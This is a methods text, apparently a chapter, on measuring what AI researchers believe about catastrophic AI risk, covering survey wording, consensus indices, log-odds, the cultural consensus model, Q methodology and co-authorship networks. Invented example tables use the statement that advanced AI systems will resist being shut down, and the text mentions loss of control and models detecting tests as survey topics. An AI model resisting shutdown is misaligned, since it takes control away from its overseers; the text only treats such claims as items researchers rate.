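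### What researchers name without a prompt

O'Donovan and colleagues asked people "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They built their sampling frame from 43,325 AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, which had 165,226 different authors, and invited a random 99,516 of those authors. The survey ran in English for a month in the summer of 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

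O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for this survey, while Grace puts it at 4% and contrasts it with 15% for her own AI Impacts survey. Her comparison is slightly unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only people who finished and ticked "yes" on the consent form. The 7.6% is the comparable figure, since it includes all 7,595 people who started. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 5.3% (5,318 people) for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for AI Impacts. On both measures, the AI Impacts rate was about twice as high or more.

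Of the 3,718 people who wrote about their greatest worry, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers in these categories have little to do with catastrophe and one answer could go into as many as three categories (the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%). So a small minority of researchers, somewhere between 3.4% and 12%, have a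 greatest worry that resembles what AI Impacts asks about.

Of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable (51% of the sample), 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. In this survey, as in Field's, researchers who took the prospect of very advanced AI seriously were more likely to worry about catastrophe.

### How wording changes the answers

An open question and a request for a probability measure different things, so a person's answers to them can seem far apart and still be consistent. Someone may think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers think this way. When respondents rated scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% considered AI-assisted misinformation a substantial or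 extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Misinformation therefore ranks above loss of control in both surveys, even though their headline results appear to conflict.

Asking respondents to rate a list of concerns can exaggerate how worried they are, because marking one more item as worrying takes almost no effort. An open question can understate their concern, since it records only what comes to mind first, and someone with ten serious worries may look the same as someone with one.

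Even small changes to a probability question can matter. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions, which ask about the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment:

1. caused by future AI advances;
2. caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years;
3. caused by humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems.

In 2023 the general version of the question and the version with a deadline both had a median answer of 5%, but the version about losing control of AI had a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the difference comes from either chance or the wording. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine.

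None of the three versions separates extinction from disempowerment. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low because several respondents described other disasters in their comments. The summit's question has the same ambiguity. Reporting either median as a "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

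The format in which respondents give probabilities may matter even more. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which respondents first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. She replies that, to her knowledge, this result has been found only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Her second point is a persuasive defence of the median. A survey could still easily test whether the format has the same effect on AI researchers by giving a few hundred of them the "1 in X" version.

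Questions about dates have similar problems. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and gives others a year and asks for the probability. Someone who would answer 2045 for a 50% chance ought to answer 50% if asked about 2045. Each person gets only one format, so AI Impacts can only compare the two groups' answers, but any difference between them beyond chance must come from the format. Grace says AI Impacts has kept all the versions because earlier rounds showed that framing affects answers. The summit's guests gave the year for a 50% chance of AGI, so a fair comparison would use only the AI Impacts respondents who got that format.

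The largest documented framing effect is on forecast dates. In December 2024, researchers gave 2042 for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation can be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't fully understand it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such framing effects as a general limitation of expert surveys.

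### Comparing 25%, 5% and 3%

These surveys make it easy to claim that safety researchers are five times as worried as other AI researchers, or that hardly any AI researchers share their concern. Both claims would come from comparing these numbers:

| | Summit guests | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| What it is | Median probability | Median probability | Share of people |
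| Who answered | 59 guests at a meeting for leaders in existential safety | Authors at six AI venues | Authors of AI preprints |
| When | February 2026 | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Subject | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Existential risk as the one greatest worry |

The 3% can't be compared with the other two figures, because even if every AI researcher gave extinction a probability of 25%, only 3% might name it as their greatest worry. Nobody has put the open question to a sample of safety researchers. Most of the summit's guests wanted more work on AI-assisted takeover by humans, so some of them might well have named that, and a coder might have classified that answer as malicious use or concentration of power.

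The 25% and the 5% are at least both probabilities, but medians exaggerate the gap between them for the same reason they exaggerated the change between 2023 and 2024. The share of people who gave at least 10% is a steadier measure. It was 51% among the AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 and at least 75% at the summit, where the lower quartile of answers was 14%.

The surveys' dates may explain some of the difference. The mean answer to the AI Impacts question rose by 2.1 points in the 14 months between October 2023 and December 2024. At the same rate, it would have reached about 20.4% another 14 months later, when the summit's guests answered. Their mean was 34.1%, so the date would account for roughly 4 of the 18 points between the two surveys. This estimate is rough because the response rate also fell between the two AI Impacts rounds.

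Opinion may also have moved faster since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, which polled 103 AI researchers. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already existed, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and the survey has no earlier round for comparison.

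The remaining 14 points come from some mixture of who was asked and what they were asked. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, which should raise answers, but it also set a deadline of 2100, which should lower them. The deadline's effect is probably small, since adding a 100-year limit left the AI Impacts median unchanged. The difference in population could easily account for all 14 points. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a mean answer 34 points higher than that of the AI Impacts respondents, and Field's results also suggest a large difference between safety researchers and everyone else. It is unknown how the 14 points divide, because no survey has asked both populations the same question in the same month.

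#### A design that would separate them

One study could do it, provided that the same organisation ran it under the same name for everyone:

1. Draw one random sample from a broad list of AI safety researchers and another from authors at the main AI venues. Move anyone who is on both lists into the safety group.
2. Start by asking everyone for their one greatest worry. This has to come before any mention of extinction, or it is no longer an open question.
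3. Give each person, at random, one of four probability questions: extinction or disempowerment from AI, extinction alone from AI, disempowerment alone from AI, or extinction or disempowerment from any cause. All four should have the same deadline.
4. Have coders sort the open answers without knowing which group a person belongs to, using categories fixed in advance.
5. Repeat the study a year later with some of the same people and some new ones.

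Comparing the two groups' answers to the same question in the same month shows the effect of population. Comparing two versions of a question within one group shows the effect of wording, and comparing the same version across years shows the effect of time. Answers from people who take the survey twice show whether individuals changed their minds or the sample changed.

The required sample size is manageable. About 62 answers per version in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 51% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. Four versions would need about 250 safety researchers, so the investigator would have to invite about 450 at the 56% response rate that Clarke and colleagues achieved in 2020. Detecting smaller differences, such as the one between extinction and disempowerment within the safety group, would require more people than the field can easily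 supply.

Wording may also affect safety researchers and their colleagues differently. Many safety researchers will have settled on a probability before they see the questionnaire, while an engineer who has hardly thought about the subject may make one up on the spot and be more easily influenced by the phrasing. If so, the measured gap between the two groups would depend on the wording, and the study would have to report the effect of wording separately for each group.

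## Turning individual answers into a measure of agreement

Most of the surveys described so far report averages, but a group that agrees can have the same average as one that is deeply divided. Suppose that three groups of 100 researchers rate the statement "Advanced AI systems will resist being shut down" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Invented group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Consensus index |
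| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Evenly spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| Split | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3 | 1.92 | 0.06 |

Nobody in the split group chose 3, so its mean of 3 wrongly suggests a shared neutral view. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, does separate the groups. In the united group, 80 people are at the mean and 20 are one point away, so the average squared distance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45.

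### An index for ordered scales

The size of a standard deviation depends on the length of the scale, so 1.4 would mean something different on CaML's 11-point scale. The last column of the table uses an index by William Tastle and Mark Wierman that runs from 0 (half the answers at each end) to 1 (everyone in the same category) on a scale of any length. Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give the formula:

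consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose category xᵢ, μ is the mean and d is the width of the scale, which is 4 for a scale from 1 to 5. In the united group, 20% of people are one point from the mean, so the index is 1 + 0.2 × log₂(0.75), or 0.92. In the split group it is 1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.75), or 0.06.

A group whose answers are spread evenly across a five-point scale has a consensus of 0.43. Readers could easily mistake this for moderate agreement, although a group would get the same score if its members chose their answers at random. Documentation for the statistics software Stan describes the reverse measure, "dissention", which is one minus consensus. It gives the value for an even spread as 0.5, but on a five-point scale the formula gives 0.57.

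Tastle and Wierman built their index on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly answers are spread over categories. Entropy alone can't measure agreement on an ordered scale because it ignores the order of the categories. A group with half its answers at 3 and half at 4 has the same entropy as one with half at 1 and half at 5.

The index can also distinguish groups that have the same mean and standard deviation. If half of a group chooses 2 and half chooses 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. A group in which three quarters choose 3, an eighth choose 1 and an eighth choose 5 has the same mean and standard deviation. The index is 0.58 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. It is debatable whether the second group is more united, since a quarter of its members are split between opposite extremes. Publishing the number of people in each category is safer and takes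 up only one line of a table.

The index uses a mean and distances from it, so it assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", although Tastle and Tastle present it as a measure for ordinal scales. *Statistics of Ordinal Variation* offers alternatives, also scaled from 0 to 1, that use the share of people at or below each category and don't assume equal steps.

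Neither the consensus index nor the standard deviation shows what people agree on. The index is 1 whether everyone strongly agrees or everyone strongly disagrees. Tastle and Tastle propose a variant, "strength of consensus", that measures distances from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean and doubles the width of the scale. It ranges from 1 if everyone strongly agrees to 0 if everyone strongly disagrees. But like an average, it barely separates the united group, which scores 0.58, from the split group, which scores 0.51. An investigator would do better to report both the mean and the consensus index.

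#### Thresholds for consensus

Some studies define consensus with a rule instead of calculating an index. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users, were to each risk. The study counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% equaled the median. By this rule, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

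The study concludes that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be right, but the rule probably accounts for some of the difference. A median of 5 requires at least half the answers to be 5, so a few more are enough to pass 60%, while a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chose 3. The 90% requirement is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only two categories are within a point of 5 and three are within a point of 3. The scale also stops at 5, so people who would have gone higher had to choose 5.

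A narrow margin of error around a mean isn't evidence of agreement either. On average, the same experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval reflects how precisely the study estimated the average, and it would shrink if more experts took part, however much they disagreed.

### Probabilities from 5% to 95%

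Guests at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment anywhere from 5% to 95%. Measuring disagreement between such answers in percentage points can mislead. The gap between 1% and 10% is nine points, the same as between 46% and 55%, but someone who answers 10% thinks the outcome is ten times as likely as someone who answers 1% does.

These two gaps differ in size when measured in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

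| Two answers | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46% and 55% | 9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 50% and 95% | 45 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 0.01% and 1% | 1 | 101 | 4.6 |

The ratio of the odds shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from one answer to the other. To go from 1% to 10%, a person who follows the rules of probability needs evidence 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Log-odds are therefore suited to measuring how differently two researchers read the evidence, especially when many answers are small.

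Log-odds are less suitable for deciding what to do. A government that weighs policies by expected deaths should care much more about the difference between 50% and 95% than about the difference between 0.01% and 1%, although the first gap is smaller in log-odds. Log-odds are also infinite for answers of 0% and 100%, so the investigator has to drop those answers or replace them with something like 0.1% and 99.9%, and this choice can greatly affect the result.

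A single very small answer can sharply lower an average of log-odds. Suppose five people answer 5%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 95%. Their mean is 33%, and averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 26%. If one of the people who answered 5% had written 0.01% instead, the mean would fall only to 32%, but the log-odds average would fall to 9%. Few people can tell whether they believe 0.01% or 0.1%, so an average that depends so heavily on the difference is not very trustworthy. The median is 10% in both cases. Medians and quartiles also correspond to the same people's answers whether these are expressed as probabilities or log-odds, so they are a good default for summarising probabilities.

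Averages can also hide disagreement when each person gives a probability distribution rather than a single rating. Participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the study's main chart shows the average distribution for each risk. An average of 20 points on "catastrophic" could mean that every expert gave it 20, or that a fifth gave it 100 and the rest gave it 0. The study did not apply its consensus rule to these answers, because thresholds for a single rating don't suit distributions. Its data are public, so another investigator could still report how much of the variation comes from differences between experts and how much from uncertainty within each expert's answer.

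### Which beliefs go together

Indices of consensus treat one statement at a time. To find out whether beliefs come in packages, as Field did when he identified two world views, an investigator needs everyone's answers to many statements. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
2. Calculate the correlation for every pair of columns. It is +1 if people who rate one statement higher than average always rate the other proportionally higher, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if the relationship is perfectly reversed.
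3. Turn the correlations into distances, for example by subtracting each from 1, so that statements with similar patterns of answers are close together.
4. Join the two closest statements, then the next closest statements or groups, and stop when those remaining are far apart.
5. Shuffle the answers within each column, so that any real links disappear, and repeat the analysis. Clusters as tight as those in the shuffled data are no better than chance.

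People often skip the last step. Nine statements make 36 pairs, and about two of those pairs would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if no two beliefs were related.

An investigator can also compare rows to cluster the people instead of the statements. Either way, the result describes how answers vary, not how much people agree. The table shows two invented fields of 100 researchers who say whether AI systems will resist shutdown and whether a catastrophe is likely.

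| Invented field | Accept both | Accept only resistance | Accept only catastrophe | Accept neither | Support for each claim | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad agreement | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Deadlock | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 1 |

Treating correlation as a sign of shared belief would rank these fields in the wrong order. The deadlocked field has highly organised opinions, but a minister who asked it for advice would get two opposite answers.

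Correlations also can't distinguish two camps from a single scale running from relaxed to worried, and clustering may not help. If researchers were spread evenly along such a scale, and their place on it determined all their answers, a program set to find two clusters would split the scale in the middle. The clusters would account for 75% of the variation, even though two people on either side of the split could hold almost identical opinions. To show that camps exist, the investigator has to find that few people fall between them, preferably in a second sample as well. The difference matters because people in the middle of a scale can broker a compromise, and a field with two camps may have nobody to do it.

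### The cultural consensus model

Anthropologists often have to describe a community's beliefs without knowing in advance what those beliefs are or which members know them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a way to estimate both from the pattern of agreement alone. In their example, tennis players asked about tennis would agree with one another more than non-players would, because the players know the answers and the non-players are guessing.

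The model gives each person a number D, called their cultural competence, which is the probability that they know the community's answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know it guesses. For true-false questions, two people i and j give matching answers in these cases:

- Both know the answer. This has probability Dᵢ × Dⱼ, and they always match.
- At least one of them is guessing. This has probability 1 − Dᵢ × Dⱼ, and they match half the time by luck.

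Adding the two gives:

P(match) = Dᵢ × Dⱼ + (1 − Dᵢ × Dⱼ) / 2 = (1 + Dᵢ × Dⱼ) / 2

If one person has a D of 0.8 and the other 0.5, they should match on (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 70%, of the questions.

Investigators don't know D, but they can estimate it from how often people's answers match. Doubling a pair's share of matches and subtracting 1 gives an estimate of Dᵢ × Dⱼ. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 70% of questions, Ana and Chen on 74%, and Ben and Chen on 65%. The three estimated products are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of Ana's D, which is 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64. Her D is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.5 and Chen's 0.6. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the values that fit best.

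The last step is to estimate the community's answers, giving more weight to people with a higher D. Someone with a D of 0.8 gives the community's answer 90% of the time (80% from knowledge and 10% from lucky guesses), while someone with a D of 0.2 gives it 60% of the time. If they disagree, the better-informed person has an 86% chance of being right. At least six people with a D of 0.2 would all have to give the opposite answer to outweigh that person.

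Romney and colleagues tested the model on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The estimates of D, based only on matches, correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the model recovered the right answer to 39 questions. With four students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37. They calculated that if the average D is 0.7, nine people give at least a 95% chance of settling each question with 99% confidence. Such small samples would be useful in AI safety, where specialists are few and busy.

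#### Testing for a single culture

The model assumes that everyone has the same set of community answers in mind, that people answer independently of one another, and that the questions are equally difficult. If these assumptions hold, one number per person can reproduce the whole table of matches, apart from chance variation.

Factor analysis can check this by breaking the table into separate patterns, or factors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table it accounts for. If there is one culture, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, the rest should be small, and everyone should have a positive value on the first factor. In the general-knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five.

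Romney and colleagues also applied the test to interviews in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so they seemed to share one set of beliefs about contagion. When 23 people said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. The other 12 didn't form a single culture even when analysed separately. The townspeople seemed to disagree about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, even though they shared those terms.

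A field can pass the test even when its members are split on an important question. Suppose that 50 AI safety researchers answer 40 statements. A camp of 30 and a camp of 20 hold the same views on 36 of them and opposite views on the other four, which concern whether to halt AI development. Everyone has a D of 0.8 for their own camp's answers. Leaving chance variation aside, the first eigenvalue would be about nine times the second and everybody's value would be positive, so this field would pass more comfortably than the general-knowledge test did. On each disputed statement, about 29 people would give one answer and 21 the other, yet the model would put the odds that the larger camp's answer is the common one at more than ten million to one.

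The eigenvalue ratio alone can't detect even total polarisation. If two camps gave opposite answers to every statement, one factor would account for the whole table, and only the negative values for one of the camps would reveal the split. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to the ratio, based on how much the supposed common answers improve predictions of what people say. Calculating such a measure separately for each statement would expose the four disputed ones.

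Deference is a more serious threat to the independence assumption in AI safety. If most of the researchers in a sample repeat the opinions of one admired colleague, they will match one another on everything. The model will then treat their answers as the community's and give each of them a D close to 1, even if the colleague was guessing. A few people who copied a guesser would do less harm, because they would match everyone else only about half the time and get a D near 0. A habit of answering "true" when unsure also produces extra matches. Romney and colleagues suggest checking for this by repeating the analysis with covariances, which aren't affected by the habit.

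The name "competence" is misleading outside anthropology, because a researcher who carefully works out that the rest of the field is wrong will get a low D, as though they knew little about the subject. Small differences in D may also be due to chance, a concern that *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* raises about many uses of the model. If everyone had a true D of 0.6 and answered 20 true-false statements, about a third of the estimates would fall outside the range from 0.42 to 0.78 by luck alone.

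A shared answer can also be false. In the general-knowledge test, the model got one question wrong, which was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Most students said yes, but the star was Kirk Douglas. The researchers could spot the mistake because they had an answer key, which doesn't exist for statements about what future AI systems will do.

#### The nearest application to AI

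No published study seems to have applied the model to AI safety researchers or to AI experts more generally. The closest is Gürkan and Suchow's (2024) *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, which uses answers from 2,105 American adults to 62 questions about AI's benefits, dangers and regulation. The polling firm Morning Consult collected the answers in September 2021. Gürkan and Suchow's version of the model works with ratings and estimates the number of cultures from the data.

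Gürkan and Suchow found four cultures, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members, and conclude that Americans don't hold uniform beliefs about responsible AI. But the smallest culture was consistently more positive than the others and the one with 218 members was consistently more negative, so part of the result could reflect differences along a single scale from hostile to enthusiastic. Gürkan and Suchow prefer their method to latent class analysis, another way of sorting respondents into groups, because they say latent class analysis cannot infer the beliefs shared within each group. That is a little unfair, since it does estimate how the members of each group tend to answer. The cultural consensus model adds an estimate of how closely each person follows their group.

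None of the surveys of AI safety researchers described earlier has suitable data for the original model, which needs a few dozen questions of similar difficulty, answered privately. The questions can be true-false, multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank. The model would probably work best on claims about the present, such as whether today's AI models can tell when someone is testing them. A researcher whose forecast differs from the majority's probably disagrees with the majority, but the model would count that answer as a guess by someone who didn't know. *Cultural consensus theory* (2007) describes an informal version with fewer assumptions, which may be a better starting point.

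### Ranking statements and grouping people

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, also compares people instead of statements. It asks them to rank statements against one another, so that they reveal their priorities. A study has roughly these steps:

1. Collect what people say about a subject from interviews and publications, and choose perhaps 40 statements that cover the range of opinion.
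2. Ask each participant to place the statements on a grid, from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has a fixed number of spaces in each column, with few at the ends and many in the middle.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of participants.
4. Use factor analysis to find groups of participants who sorted the statements in similar ways.
5. Build a typical ranking for each group, and interview members about why they put certain statements at the ends.

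A grid for nine statements might have one space at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at +1 and one at +2. Everyone fills the same spaces, so the correlation between two participants has a simple form:

r = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (2 × sum of squared positions)

The squared positions in this grid add up to 12. If two people's grids differ only in that the statements at +2 and 0 are swapped, the squared differences are 4 and 4, so the correlation is 1 − 8/24, or 0.67.

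Statements that every group places in about the same position are candidates for shared beliefs, and statements that the groups place far apart show what divides them. Among AI safety researchers, one group might put the danger of misaligned systems at the top and another the danger of people using AI to seize power. The method could find these viewpoints with 30 or 40 participants, but it couldn't show how common each one is, because investigators usually choose participants for variety.

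The fixed grid removes information about how strongly people believe anything. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of catastrophe and someone who thinks there is a 1% chance could rank nine possible causes in the same order, and their correlation would be 1. Q methodology can therefore show agreement about relative importance between people who disagree about whether there is much to worry about. An investigator could fix this by also asking participants how likely they think catastrophe is.

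*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much apparent agreement can depend on whether experts have to choose between risks. When its experts rated risks separately, they could call many of them dangerous without deciding which mattered most, and they gave 18 of the 24 an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. When they had to pick the three that concerned them most, no more than 26.8% of them picked any one risk, and the study describes the result as dispersion rather than consensus. (If everyone had picked at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.) The questions differ in other ways too, since experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew about but could choose any of the 24 as a top concern.

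### What researchers think their colleagues believe

To measure perceived agreement, an investigator asks each person for their own view and an estimate of how many others share it, then compares the average estimate with the actual share. Psychologists distinguish two common errors in these estimates. False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinion. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it.

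In both of these invented surveys, 60% of researchers support a pause in AI development:

| Invented survey | Supporters' average estimate of support | Opponents' average estimate of support | Overall average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False consensus | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 35% | 25% | 31% |

In the false consensus survey, each side thinks it is in the majority. Opponents' estimate is off by 30 points, but the overall estimate is only six points too low, which would look quite accurate in a summary. Investigators should therefore report the estimates separately for supporters and opponents. In the pluralistic ignorance survey, both sides wrongly think that most researchers oppose a pause.

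A person's own opinion is some evidence about everyone else's, so supporters and opponents of a view can reasonably give different estimates of its support. Someone who had no other information, and started out thinking every level of support equally likely, should estimate 67% if they are in favour and 33% if they are against. Such a gap is harder to justify among researchers who have each talked to a hundred colleagues.

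The largest example from AI research is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022 of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents gave their views on controversial questions and predicted how the others would answer. They greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in the usefulness of benchmarks and in the power of larger models to solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many valued interdisciplinary science. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey similarly underestimated their community's enthusiasm for multidisciplinary work. The opinions in the NLP survey predate ChatGPT and will have changed, but the results show that researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe about their field's central questions.

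Michael and colleagues asked people to predict the survey's own results, while AE Studio asked people what the alignment community as a whole believed. AE Studio then compared these descriptions of the community with its respondents' own views. If those respondents were unusual, they could have described the community correctly and still appeared to be wrong. Asking people to predict the survey's results avoids this problem, although they then have to guess who the other respondents are.

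Predictions about colleagues' answers can also help to interpret a vote. The cultural consensus model needs many questions to estimate who is well informed. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a method that can handle a single question because it uses both each person's answer and their prediction of how others will answer. This could be useful in AI safety, where a survey may contain only one question about a given technical claim.

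### How the choice of statements sets the result

All these measures depend on what the investigator asks. Suppose that 100 researchers have definite views on the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them say 1%, a quarter 5%, a quarter 20% and a quarter 60%. Their agreement with four possible statements would be very different:

| Statement | Likely agreement |
| --- | --- |
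| AI poses a serious risk that deserves attention | Close to 100% |
| The probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is at least 0.1% | 100% |
| It is at least 10% | 50% |
| It is at least 50% | 25% |

Almost everyone agrees with the statement about a serious risk because each person can decide what "serious" means. Putting a number on the risk usually breaks the consensus, but everyone accepts the 0.1% version, which is just as precise as the 10% version. A precise statement divides people only if its threshold falls within the range of their opinions. An investigator could therefore make the field look united or in disarray with these same 100 people by choosing which statement to use.

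*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* nearly had this kind of problem. The organisers' draft questionnaire defined catastrophic financial losses as those above $10 billion, but they raised the threshold to $100 billion after finding in pilot tests that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. With the lower threshold, experts might well have agreed that catastrophe from those risks was practically certain, but they would have been agreeing about damage that had already happened. The change left a gap in the scale, though, since a loss of $50 billion is now too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

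Vagueness can also produce apparent disagreement between people who think alike. The same study asked who was responsible for addressing risks to the welfare of AI systems. Some experts took this to mean harm to the AI systems and others harm to people, so the spread of ratings is weak evidence about their opinions, and the organisers left the item out of their charts. Another part of the study asked experts to imagine that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The organisers kept this description short because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accept that people may have imagined different policies, so two experts who both gave a 12% chance of catastrophe under those conditions may have been thinking of quite different laws.

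The proportion of statements that reach consensus depends on which statements the survey includes. If researchers agree on 8 of 20 statements, agreement is 40%. Adding ten statements that everyone accepts would raise it to 18 of 30, or 60%, even though no one's beliefs had changed. Investigators can reduce this problem by drawing statements at random from a large, published pool of claims that people in the field have made. They can also ask about each important belief at several levels of precision, from "AI poses a serious risk" to a probability with a date, and report the level at which researchers stop agreeing.

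## Co-authorship and citation networks

The results of a survey of AI safety researchers depend on who answers it. Publication records contain no statements of belief, but they avoid this problem because an investigator can collect the author lists and references of thousands of papers without contacting the researchers. The investigator then draws a graph in which people or papers are points, and joint work or citations are links.

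### From papers to a graph

To build a co-authorship network, the investigator goes through a list of papers and links every pair of authors on each one. Suppose six researchers have written four papers:

| Paper | Authors |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ira, Jo, Kim |
| 2 | Ira, Jo |
| 3 | Kim, Lee |
| 4 | Max, Nia |

This gives five links: Ira–Jo, Ira–Kim, Jo–Kim, Kim–Lee and Max–Nia. Ira and Jo have written two papers together, so their link should probably count for more. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, proposed a weight that many later studies have used. A paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between each pair of them, as if each author divided their time equally among the others. Ira and Jo get 0.5 from the first paper and 1 from the second, for a total of 1.5, while Ira and Kim get 0.5.

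Three measures describe the shape of such a graph:

- A connected component is a set of people whom some chain of links joins. Ira, Jo, Kim and Lee form the largest one here, with 67% of the researchers.
- Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Kim's is 2, because Ira and Jo can each reach Lee only through Kim. Everyone else's is 0.
- Homophily (the share of links within groups) is 80% if Ira, Jo and Kim work on safety and the others on ethics, since only the Kim–Lee link crosses between the groups.

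The 80% is less impressive than it looks. Each link has two ends, and seven of the ten ends belong to safety researchers, so many links would join two of them by luck. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with an assortativity coefficient:

r = (observed homophily − expected homophily) / (1 − expected homophily)

The expected value is the sum of the squares of each group's share of the link ends. Here it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so r is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. The coefficient is 0 when links are independent of group and 1 when every link is within a group.

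Investigators also compare a network with null models, which are randomised versions of it. They can shuffle the labels, which keeps all the links but assigns people to groups at random, or rewire the network so that each person has the same number of links but to different people. A null model that is too simple will make any co-authorship network look remarkable. In *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture*, for example, the clustering coefficient (how often two of a person's co-authors have also written together) was about 0.6, compared with roughly zero in random graphs. But every three-author paper creates a triangle, and Newman found that such papers accounted for about half of the clustering in his networks. A fairer null model would reassign authors to papers while keeping each paper's number of authors and each author's number of papers.

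Shared names also cause errors. Newman's data listed 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, about one a day, under the name T. Suzuki, almost certainly the work of several people with that name. In a study of two research communities, treating two people with the same name, one from each community, as a single person would create a false link between the communities.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conference venues

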